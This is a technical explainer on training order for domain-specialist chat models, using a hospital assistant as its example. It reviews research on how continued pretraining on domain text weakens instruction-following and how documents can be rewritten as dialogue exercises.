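# Domain pretraining and chat alignment: which should come first when building a specialist assistant

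## Base models, chat models and the possible training orders

A specialist assistant is a language model that answers questions in conversation about one field, such as medicine, law or chip design. Most organisations cannot afford to train one from scratch, so they usually start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. Developers often publish both a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a chat model, which is the base model after further training to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. An organisation that wants its field's knowledge inside the assistant has to train on text from that field, either before or after the chat training. The order matters because each round of training can undo part of what an earlier round achieved.

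Suppose a hospital wants to build an assistant for its doctors. It has three billion tokens of clinical guidelines, discharge letters and anonymised notes (a token is a word or a piece of one). It has chosen an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, which comes in a base and a chat version. It can rent the hardware, but it has nobody to write hundreds of thousands of example conversations. Researchers have run most controlled comparisons of training orders on small models or on models learning a new language, so any advice to this hospital is partly extrapolation.

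### How a base model becomes a chat model

The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training process for its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. The first used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, the second used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the third used 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents mixed in. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter version.

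A base model's output is fluent but awkward to use. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Mistral model side by side. The base version treated the instruction as text to complete, while the tuned version answered it. A base model asked for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol may well produce four more exam questions, because in its training text one exam question often follows another.

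Alignment training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on pairs of requests and good responses. The number of pairs varies widely. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, used roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations, according to Barolo. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, cite 10 million hand-annotated examples for Meta's Llama 3. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2,152,112 prompts.

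Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation on 259,922 prompts and finished with reinforcement learning. Three collections of safety prompts supply about 5% of the team's instruction-tuning prompts and about 10% of its preference prompts, so refusal training is a small, deliberate addition that another team could easily leave out of its own version.

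A base model has not had alignment training, but it may still have seen plenty of dialogue, so the line between base and chat models is not sharp. The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the middle stage of base training to prepare the model for later stages.

A model processes a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, like any other text. A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into that sequence. It marks where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, and often where each message ends. Chat training data contains these markers, and the model learns to answer when they appear. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's model library, compares two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction tags around each user message, and the other labels every speaker by role. Either model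 performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The hospital's discharge letters contain no such markers, so training a chat model on them as raw text exposes it to billions of tokens without the template.

### Continued pretraining and instruction tuning

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on a large body of text, here the hospital's. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training lowers the average

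$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Every position counts, including the letterhead and the abbreviations.

Instruction tuning can use the same formula on different data. Each record is a request and a response, laid out in the chat template. As Sebastian Raschka explains in his comparison of the training stages, many implementations leave the system and user messages out of the sum. If $R$ is the set of positions inside the assistant's response, the loss becomes

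$$L_{\text{chat}} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

During instruction tuning, the model uses the request to predict the reply, but it is not directly trained to write requests. Instruction tuning therefore pushes the weights towards producing replies, while continued pretraining on clinical notes pushes them towards producing clinical notes.

The amount of data is a poor way to tell continued pretraining from instruction tuning, and Raschka says explicitly that it is not the formal boundary. Jindal and colleagues continued pretraining on between 100 million and 1 billion tokens of news, while their cost estimate for instruction tuning assumes 25 million samples of 8,192 tokens, or about 205 billion tokens. That total is surely too high, since it assumes every sample is the maximum length, but a tenth of it would still exceed the hospital's entire archive.

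*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, gives the usual division of labour, in which continued pretraining determines what a model knows and instruction tuning controls how it responds. This holds as a rule of thumb, but Raschka points out that instruction tuning can also add narrow domain knowledge through the responses. Continued pretraining also changes how a model writes, which is why running it on a chat model is risky.

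The practice of training on domain text first predates chat models. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) started with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, and trained it further with one pass over text from a single domain (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews). The corpora ran from 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens, similar in size to the hospital's. They then trained each adapted model on labelled classification tasks. The gains were largest where the domain was far from RoBERTa's original text. The score for classifying why one computer science paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, while the score for sorting news by topic stayed at 93.9. Text from an irrelevant domain mostly made results worse. RoBERTa had no chat behaviour to lose, so the choice between adapting a base model and adapting a chat model did not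 arise.

### The routes open to the hospital

Some notation makes the options easier to compare. Write $W_{\text{base}}$ for the weights of the base model and $W_{\text{chat}}$ for those of the chat model. Both are lists of the same several billion numbers in the same order, so one can subtract them entry by entry. The result is the chat delta:

$$C = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

The difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights is also called the chat vector or instruction residual. It contains the net effect of everything the developer did to the model after the base stage, including refusal training.

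The domain update $D$ is the change in weights from training on domain text. It depends on the starting model, so we write $D_{\text{base}}$ for the change when the hospital trains the base model on its clinical text, and $D_{\text{chat}}$ for the change when it trains the chat model on the same text. $I$ is the change from any instruction tuning the hospital does itself.

| Route | Weights at the end | Checkpoints needed | Data needed |
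| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, domain text, instruction tuning | $W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}} + I$ | Base | Domain text, plus instruction data and probably preference and safety data |
| Chat model, domain text | $W_{\text{chat}} + D_{\text{chat}}$ | Chat | Domain text |
| Chat model, domain text, repair | $W_{\text{chat}} + D_{\text{chat}}$, then a correction | Chat, with the original kept if the repair is a merge | Domain text, plus chat data for some repairs |
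| Base model, domain text, plus the chat delta | $W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}} + C$ | Base and chat | Domain text |

Training the base model on domain text and then instruction-tuning it follows the 2020 recipe, except that the last step trains the model for conversation instead of classification. This order gives the hospital full control over the assistant's behavior and full responsibility for it.

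According to Jindal and colleagues, the least expensive option is to train the chat model on the archive and stop there, provided the model keeps its ability to follow instructions. In their experiments, this training weakened that ability.

The hospital could repair the damaged model by instruction-tuning it again or by merging it with the original chat model. Merging combines the two sets of weights, usually by a weighted average, and needs no chat data. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) uses merging for clinical models. It continues pretraining an instruction-tuned model on a domain corpus, then merges the result with the untouched original by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. In replay, a related precaution, the team mixes general or chat data into the domain text during training.

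Adding the chat delta takes very little compute compared with training, since it only involves subtracting and adding weights. However, the developer must have released both the base and chat versions, and some do not. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its size when they wrote, has no released base model. A hospital that wants to use that model is limited to the chat-first routes.

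Because $W_{\text{chat}} = W_{\text{base}} + C$, the unrepaired chat-first model equals $W_{\text{base}} + C + D_{\text{chat}}$. It differs from the chat-delta model only in its domain update. If training on the clinical text changed the weights identically from both starting points, the two routes would produce the same assistant. There is no reason to expect identical changes, since each training step depends on the weights it starts from.

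### Forgetting, and the data nobody publishes

All these routes try to avoid or repair catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks, caused when updates that improve a model on a new task disturb the internal representations that supported the earlier ones. There is a trade-off because a model has to change enough to learn but stay stable enough to retain what it has learned. In the classical form of the problem, the goal is low error on all tasks so far, with little or no access to the old data.

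The hospital is in almost exactly this position, because the old task is being a chat model and the developer has not released the data for it. Jindal and colleagues note that the instruction-tuning sets behind Llama, Qwen and other leading models are not public, and Barolo points out that open weights do not mean open data. A team that starts from the base model must find a substitute for alignment data it has never seen. If it starts from the chat model instead, it risks damaging the existing alignment and cannot repeat the original training.

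Olmo 3 is an exception, because a team could in principle train the base model on its own text and then rerun the developer's alignment stages. For the 32B reasoning model, those stages took about nine days, which would cost roughly $440,000 at the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour if the whole cluster was in use throughout. Few hospitals would do this, even with the data available.

Damage to a chat model is also easy to miss. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model adapted to a domain starts with many behaviours that the target benchmark does not measure but that remain useful, such as the ordinary reading comprehension needed for a medical answer. If the hospital tests only on medical exam questions, it could see the score rise and never notice that the assistant had stopped following requests for short answers. Hou and colleagues cite work in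 which training aligned models on a sequence of new tasks weakened both instruction-following and safety alignment.

They also cite a more hopeful finding by Zheng and colleagues, that part of the measured loss is "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the underlying knowledge in its weights but no longer readily applies it to the task. Where that is true, a light repair may be enough. It is less clear that the same holds for refusals, which are behaviour rather than knowledge.

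### What IFEval measures

Much of the evidence on lost chat behaviour rests on one benchmark, IFEval. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as answering in at least a given number of words, using no commas, or wrapping the whole output in JSON. They report the share of single instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. Each share has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after markdown emphasis or its first or last line is removed, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure.

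The test separates base models from chat models well. Jindal and colleagues measured strict whole-prompt scores of 9.1% for the Llama 3 8B base model and 35.3% for its chat version. Ettinger and colleagues report 85.6% for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a chat model of similar size. Prompt format and scoring, as well as training, probably contribute to such a wide gap between the two chat models, so comparisons are safest within a single paper.

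IFEval does not test whether an answer is true. For example, one prompt requires an answer of less than 487 words on who built the first artificial ice rink, and the program checks the length. An answer with the wrong paracetamol dose would pass the same kind of check if it were short enough.

A good IFEval score can also overstate how well a model follows precise instructions in general. The 32B Olmo 3.1 Instruct model scores 88.8 on IFEval, which its developers used during development, but 39.7 on IFBench, a similar test they held back. The score also depends heavily on the tuning data. In trials on the earlier Olmo 2, adding prompts with precise instructions to the tuning mix raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1, while adding safety prompts instead lowered it to 56.0. The hospital would need a separate test for refusals.

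## What a chat model loses when it is trained on raw domain text

The hospital's cheapest option is to train the chat model on its archive and stop there. This can make the model worse at following requests, even though nothing in a discharge letter teaches it to ignore them. The training changes the same weights that produce the chat behaviour, and the letters contain nothing that would preserve it.

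### Why documents weaken the habit of answering

At every position in a text, a language model computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the next token in the document is $x_t$, the gradient of the continued-pretraining loss at that position is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\bigl(-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\bigr) = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = x_t],$$

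where the last term is 1 for the token in the document and 0 for all others. A training step moves against the gradient. It raises the score of the document's token and lowers every other score in proportion to its current probability. The biggest push downwards falls on tokens that the chat model rated likely and the clinician did not write.

A clinical guideline might open with a list of the questions it covers. After "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?", a chat model assigns substantial probability to the start of an answer, but the guideline continues with another question. Training on this text therefore makes an answer less likely and another question more likely, moving the model toward the behavior of a base model. Because every token counts toward the training loss, the model is also trained to write questions, headings and reference numbers.

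The same applies to requests with conditions, such as a word limit. Clinical notes don't pair a request for an answer under fifty words with a forty-word answer, so training on them never reinforces the connection between the two. The model keeps its ability to follow such conditions only if the updates happen not to disrupt it.

A chat model also learns to stop, which it does by producing an end-of-turn marker when its reply is finished. If the chat format has its own marker for this, raw text never contains it, so training on raw text lowers the marker's score, if only slightly, at every position. Documents do end, but after hundreds or thousands of tokens, and not because a question has been answered. A model that has partly unlearned stopping keeps writing, and its output easily falls into a loop when the software nearly always picks the most probable next token.

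The damage may be smaller than all this implies, because raw domain text has no chat template markers and so never directly trains the model on replying to a user. A model that kept documents and conversations well separated in its weights would lose little. How much training on documents changes the model's behavior in conversations has to be measured.

### A billion tokens of Chinese

In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) measured forgetting in Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had already put through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained the model on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages, in batches of four million tokens, which is only about 250 weight updates.

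To test the output, they gave each model 2,000 sentences from TED talks, in English and in Chinese. Their measure of repetition is

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-token sequences}}{\text{number of } n\text{-token sequences}},$$

computed over the prompt and the output together. A rep-4 of 0.55 means that 55% of the four-token sequences duplicate another one in the same text. Truthfulness is the probability that a model assigns to the true reference answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Toxicity is the share of responses that a classifier flags when the prompts are statements about minority groups. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

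| Measure | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after 1B tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese replies to Chinese prompts | 79.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| Repetition (rep-4), English prompts | 0.843 | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| Repetition (rep-4), Chinese prompts | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Truthfulness, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Toxic responses, English | 20.30% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
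| Toxic responses, Chinese | 24.80% | 0.22% | 5.74% |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |

When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the original chat model gave an orderly answer in English. The retrained model answered in Chinese but stated three times that the city has a long history and abundant cultural resources. This repetition probably comes from the base model, which repeats itself heavily in both languages. The Chinese corpus has a rep-4 of only 0.141, so the retrained model didn't copy the habit from its data. The retrained model also moved back toward the base model on English truthfulness, losing 4.4 of the 5.6 points that alignment training had added.

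The jump in repetition on Chinese prompts is exaggerated, though. The original chat model answered 99% of those prompts in English, so the rise from 0.103 to 0.552 mostly compares its English with the new model's Chinese. Nobody knows how repetitive the original's Chinese would have been. The English prompts allow a cleaner comparison, and they show a real but modest rise from 0.080 to 0.137. The toxicity scores on Chinese prompts have the same mismatch in languages, and toxicity hardly changed in English.

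MMLU went up by 2.5 points, while two English commonsense tests, ARC and HellaSwag, fell by 1.6 and 1.0. The paper's text says almost all the retrained models improved on both, but its table shows otherwise. All these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, usually after several worked examples. The model never has to write a reply, stop at the right point or follow a format, so it could lose most of its chat behaviour without its scores falling.

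English sample answers stayed well organised, but one on Java and Python introduced the false claim that Python does not manage memory automatically. The original was correct on this point. This is a single example, but neither the repetition score nor MMLU would catch this kind of error.

### Freezing layers and using small adapters

If chat behaviour depends on particular parts of the network, a team could protect it by freezing those parts, which keeps their weights unchanged during training. Li and Lee tried freezing the first or last ten layers, the attention modules (which move information between positions) or the feed-forward modules (which process each position separately). They also tried two kinds of adapter, which add a small number of trainable values to a frozen model. LoRA adds low-rank matrices to some attention weights, and (IA)³ rescales certain internal signals. The table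 orders the settings by how often the model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese.

| Setting | Trainable share of weights | Chinese replies | Repetition (rep-4) | Toxic responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (IA)³ | 0.009% | 1.1% | 0.109 | 0.17% |
| (IA)³, tenfold learning rate | 0.009% | 4.1% | 0.143 | 0.11% |
| LoRA | 0.062% | 28.9% | 0.244 | 0.79% |
| Attention frozen | 68.1% | 58.5% | 0.401 | 3.15% |
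| Only feed-forward trained | 64.2% | 58.6% | 0.409 | 3.39% |
| Only attention trained | 31.9% | 62.0% | 0.441 | 3.27% |
| Feed-forward frozen | 35.8% | 63.8% | 0.443 | 3.31% |
| Last ten layers frozen | 70.0% | 76.3% | 0.524 | 4.69% |
| All weights trained | 100% | 83.5% | 0.552 | 5.74% |
| First ten layers frozen | 70.0% | 89.2% | 0.599 | 7.12% |
| LoRA, tenfold learning rate | 0.062% | 90.9% | 0.621 | 7.97% |

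Across the settings in the table, repetition increases in the same order as Chinese replies. The settings that forgot least had also learned the least of the new language, and (IA)³ at the standard learning rate had barely changed the model. Training only a small number of weights does not in itself protect the model. At the higher learning rate, LoRA trained less than a thousandth of the weights and still produced more repetition than full training.

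A rough calculation suggests why the two columns agree so well. If each model's English answers had the same rep-4 as the original chat model's (0.103), its Chinese answers would have had a rep-4 between 0.59 and 0.67 in all nine settings that produced a fair amount of Chinese. On this reading, freezing mostly changed how often the model wrote Chinese and did little to improve its Chinese.

Training on clinical English involves no switch of language, so the hospital would not see this particular effect. It should still expect a trade-off between learning from the archive and preserving chat behaviour. If a training setting leaves chat behaviour unchanged, the model may have learned nothing from the archive, and the hospital can only tell by also testing its clinical knowledge.

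### A billion tokens of English news

The experiment by Jindal and colleagues is closer to the hospital's case because the new text is in a language the chat model already handles well. They collected about two million news articles, averaging 650 tokens each, published between December 2023 and September 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. They packed the articles into sequences of 4,096 tokens and used attention masks to prevent the model from attending across articles. They then continued pretraining the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens.

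The table gives the results for the chat version. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning.

| Test | Original | 100M tokens | 500M tokens | 1B tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, whole prompt, strict | 35.3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 22.6 |
| IFEval, whole prompt, loose | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| GSM8K, strict answer format | 75.0 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
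| GSM8K, any answer format | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| HellaSwag | 75.8 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 51.7 |

The strict IFEval score fell by nearly 13 points, more than the 10 points mentioned in the paper's text. The base model scored 9.1, so training on news articles removed about half of what alignment training had added. The loose score fell just as far, so the model was failing to follow instructions, not just adding extra text or formatting to correct answers.

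Scores fell on tests where the model has to write out an answer, such as IFEval, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but stayed within about two points of the original on tests where it only ranks fixed options.

Truthfulness did not fall, unlike in the Chinese experiment. The difference is hard to explain because the two teams used different models and prompts, but training a chat model on documents evidently doesn't always make it less truthful.

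The loss does not grow evenly with token count. Strict IFEval fell 6.1 points over the first 100 million tokens, 2.4 over the next 400 million, and 4.3 over the last 500 million. Almost half the damage came in the first tenth of the data, so even a short run is unsafe. With 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of about two points, which makes the 2.4-point step hard to distinguish from noise. The total fall is well outside that range and shows no sign of levelling off by one billion tokens. A straight line through the last two measurements would reach the base model's score at about 2.6 billion tokens, slightly less than the hospital's archive, though I wouldn't put much weight on a line through two noisy points.

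The experiment may exaggerate the damage. A strict IFEval score of 35.3 is low for a chat model of this size, which could mean that the team ran the test without Llama 3's chat template. The prompts would then have looked more like documents than a real user's messages do, and training on documents would have affected the model's responses to them more directly.

### Erased, or only harder to elicit?

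The two GSM8K rows show that a falling score can have more than one cause. The strict rule requires the answer in the layout shown in the worked examples, while the looser rule extracts a number from any layout. The two rules gave almost the same score for the original chat model, but after a billion tokens the scores were 12.6 points apart. So of the 19.6 points lost under the strict rule, about 7 reflect wrong answers and the rest reflect right answers in the wrong layout. The model could still do most of the arithmetic, but it followed the layout less reliably.

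Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built an experiment to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to apply it. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were absent from its earlier training data, its accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

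Zheng and colleagues then retrained the damaged model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining half contained none of the facts in the test, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when the retraining began after the first 150 steps of the new training, and 96% when it began at the end. The facts were still in the weights, but the model had lost what the team calls task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task.

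The team also compared the directions of the weight changes. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training had, apparently undoing it. Later steps moved the lower layers in almost perpendicular directions. A short calculation shows why such changes can spare old knowledge. If a layer turns inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$, and training adds a change $\Delta W$ with $W^\top \Delta W = 0$, then

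$$Y^\top \Delta Y = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0.$$

The change in the outputs is perpendicular to the old outputs, so it adds to them without overwriting them, and further training could in principle remove it. The derivation assumes a stack of linear layers, and in the real network the perpendicular changes were clearest in the lower layers. The derivation explains how knowledge could survive, but the retraining test is stronger evidence that it did.

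This account fits the early losses in the news experiment, where the first 100 million tokens caused much of the damage. It is less clear whether the remedy carries over. In the experiment on invented people, freezing the seven lowest layers and stopping early kept 44% accuracy on the old questions, against 11% with no protection, and replaying a fifth of the old data kept 77%. Yet in the Chinese experiment, freezing the first ten layers left repetition slightly worse than full training did. The two interventions differed slightly, since Zheng and colleagues also froze the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, whereas Li and Lee's parameter counts imply that they left it trainable.

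A bigger difference is what the models had to learn. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing many layers worked best when the new tasks resembled what the model already did. On a benchmark of new concepts, freezing the bottom six layers throughout training reduced accuracy on the trained material from 36% to 30%. A clinical archive is full of material that is new to the model, so freezing layers to protect the hospital's chat model could easily mean it learns less medicine.

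A more basic limit of this evidence is that both the old and the new training consisted of questions and answers, so the model remained a question-answering model throughout. Training on a billion tokens of articles or letters would be a much larger change.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, a study first released in October 2025, come closer to real domain training. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after some further stage of training, and counted how many individual questions went from right to wrong. Because a lucky guess can also turn into a wrong answer, they subtracted an estimate of those cases. With $k$ answer options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the estimate is

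$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}).$$

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, but its answers to 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and its answers to another 10% went from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 3 points of the loss, so the model forgot the answers to 7% of the questions. The steady MMLU scores in the Chinese and news experiments could hide similar changes, and gains elsewhere don't help a doctor who relies on one of the lost facts.

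Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting of general knowledge in models whose developer had trained them further on code or mathematics, where moderate means roughly 10 to 20% of questions. The mathematics models forgot more than the coding models. These figures come from prompts with a few worked examples. When the team asked the same questions through a chat template with no examples, forgetting appeared far greater. A coding model asked about a US president, for example, might reply and then add program code with the answer buried in it, so it still had most of the knowledge but no longer gave it in a usable form.

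These models started from base versions, so they had no alignment training to lose, and the result concerns how domain training hides knowledge. The study's evidence on chat models comes from its reasoning models, which their developers made by training chat models on worked solutions. Small, careful datasets caused little forgetting, but large code-only datasets caused a lot, and Harmon and colleagues attribute much of it to weaker instruction-following. For example, some models answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the prompt asked for a letter. When the team used another language model to pick out the intended answers, the extreme cases shrank but the overall pattern stayed, so formatting errors explain only part of the forgetting.

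Models trained on a broader mix of subjects generally forgot less, while supervised training and reinforcement learning did about equally well. These models are all from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 generation, and they were trained on written solutions, not raw documents. Still, the results show that a chat model can come to follow instructions less reliably even when every training example contains a request and a response.

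I think most of the factual knowledge survives, and a good part of the measured loss is a failure to use it in the expected way. It is less clear whether instruction-following also survives, because neither Li and Lee nor Jindal and colleagues gave their damaged chat models a brief course of ordinary conversations to see how quickly the behaviour came back. Zheng and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples, but their model had lost them through training on a similarly tiny dataset, not a billion tokens of text.

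The hospital can find out which problem it has by asking the trained model the same clinical questions twice, once through the chat template alone and once with a few worked examples first. If the examples restore the scores, the model still has the knowledge and needs its chat behaviour repaired. If they don't, more conversation training is unlikely to supply the missing facts.

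## Writing domain text as dialogue so that a chat model can train on it

If a chat model loses its conversational habits because the documents it trains on contain no requests or replies, one remedy is to rewrite the documents as dialogue. A program or another language model turns each document into requests and responses, which the hospital formats with the chat template. Training then computes the loss only on the responses, as instruction tuning usually does, so the new medical content comes in a format the model has already been trained on.

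### One paragraph in three forms

Suppose the archive contains this guideline entry (invented for illustration), under the title "Paracetamol in adults of low body weight":

> The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is 4 g in 24 hours. Adults who weigh less than 50 kg have a higher risk of liver damage at this dose, so the prescriber should consider a lower maximum for them.

| Form | What the model is given | What it learns to produce |
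| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw text | Only the preceding words | The whole entry, token by token |
| Masked phrase | Complete the masked words: "The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is ____." | 4 g in 24 hours |
| Reading comprehension, summary | The entry, then "What is a summary?" | Paracetamol in adults of low body weight |
| Reading comprehension, effect | The entry, then "What is the effect of: adults who weigh less than 50 kg have a higher risk of liver damage at this dose?" | The prescriber should consider a lower maximum for these patients. |
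| Reading comprehension, inference | The entry, then a question on whether its second sentence follows from, is neutral to or contradicts its first | Contradiction |

The two kinds of exchange train different abilities. The masked sentence omits the dose, so the model has to recall it, and training stores it in the weights. In the reading-comprehension exchanges, the answer is usually in the passage above the question. If the loss covers only the response, the model mostly practises reading clinical text and may not memorise the dose.

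The last row is wrong because both sentences of the guideline are true. A simple rule that treats "However" as a sign of contradiction would produce this error.

### Mining exercises from the text itself

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) introduced the reading-comprehension form in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*. They first trained the base model LLaMA-7B on raw biomedical abstracts, financial news or court opinions. The biomedical training lowered the model's average score on biomedical tasks from 44.2 to 41.7 when they prompted it, but raised the score from 64.2 to 66.5 when they fine-tuned it on each task. They concluded that the model had gained knowledge but lost some of its ability to answer questions. They also counted the tokens in each corpus that were part of a question followed by an answer, and found about 490 per million in a general web corpus,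 22.5 in the biomedical abstracts and 0.8 in the court opinions.

Their remedy uses search patterns to find connecting words and turn the sentences around them into exercises, so it needs no second language model. "Therefore" yields a question about causes or entailment, "is defined as" yields a definition exercise, and the title serves as a summary. The team appended about two exercises to each text. They also tried mixing in general instruction data. The table gives the average score on each domain's tasks.

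| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Converted text | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions alone | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Converted text and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The last two rows are the best test of conversion because they differ only in the form of the domain text. Conversion adds 2.5, 1.7 and 3.8 points. Without the general instructions, converted biomedical text only returns the model to its original score, and in finance and law the instructions alone score higher than the converted text alone. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best mixture scored 33.1, below the original model's 34.5. This drop is not visible in the average but would matter to a hospital.

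In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues apply the method to Llama-2-7b-chat, recasting the exercises as a multi-turn conversation in the model's format. The biomedical average rose from 46.2 to 50.9, and this time the licensing-exam score rose too, from 29.1 to 33.4. This shows that a chat model can gain from converted text. But they did not train the same chat model on raw text for comparison, or test its conversation or refusals.

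### IKnow: exercises for a chat model without its base

Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, start from the chat-first problem directly. They assume that the developer has withheld the base model, and that the documents arrive before users' questions about them, as when a company publishes an internal manual. A parser splits each sentence into phrases and grammatical relations, from which the team builds three kinds of exercise:

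- Masked token: the model fills in one missing token, chosen at random.
- Masked phrase: the model fills in a whole missing phrase, which is more likely to be a name, a quantity or an action.
- Text and relations: the model extracts subject–verb–object triples from a sentence, or writes the sentence from the triples.

All three use the chat format and compute the loss on the response. The baseline is ordinary next-token training on the same documents. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, updating either all the weights or only LoRA adapters. They used 3,000 articles with 18,000 questions from RepliQA and 50 scientific papers with 500 questions from SciQAG. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with the reference.

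| Training | Llama, RepliQA | Llama, SciQAG | Qwen, RepliQA | Qwen, SciQAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.71 | 39.52 | 28.73 | 37.54 |
| All weights, next token | 0.2 | 39.41 | 28.8 | 37.10 |
| All weights, masked token | 35.47 | 39.66 | 31.71 | 38.55 |
| All weights, masked phrase | 35.58 | 40.11 | 30.42 | 37.94 |
| All weights, text and relations | 36.83 | 40.00 | 29.4 | 38.30 |
| LoRA, next token | 37.19 | 39.89 | 29.31 | 37.78 |
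| LoRA, masked token | 28.13 | 39.24 | 31.86 | 38.56 |
| LoRA, masked phrase | 38.62 | 39.12 | 31.39 | 38.96 |
| LoRA, text and relations | 34.32 | 39.26 | 29.53 | 38.55 |

The dialogue exercises beat next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five exceptions involve Llama with LoRA. The more elaborate exercises beat simple token masking in only 8 of 16 cases, so the parsing they require may not be worth the effort.

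Most of the differences are small, and the team ran each experiment only once, but the drop from 34.7 to 0.2 is far too large to be chance variation. Zhang and colleagues call it catastrophic forgetting, but the score is strangely low for a model that has only forgotten how to follow instructions. Even a reply of ordinary length on the wrong subject would share words such as "the" and "of" with the reference. A score of 0.2 suggests that the output was empty or garbled, or ran on without stopping.

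The collapse required both raw text and full-parameter training, and even then it happened in only one of the four full-parameter next-token runs. Training with the same objective on the same articles raised the score to 37.2 when LoRA was used, and all three dialogue exercises improved the same model under full-parameter training.

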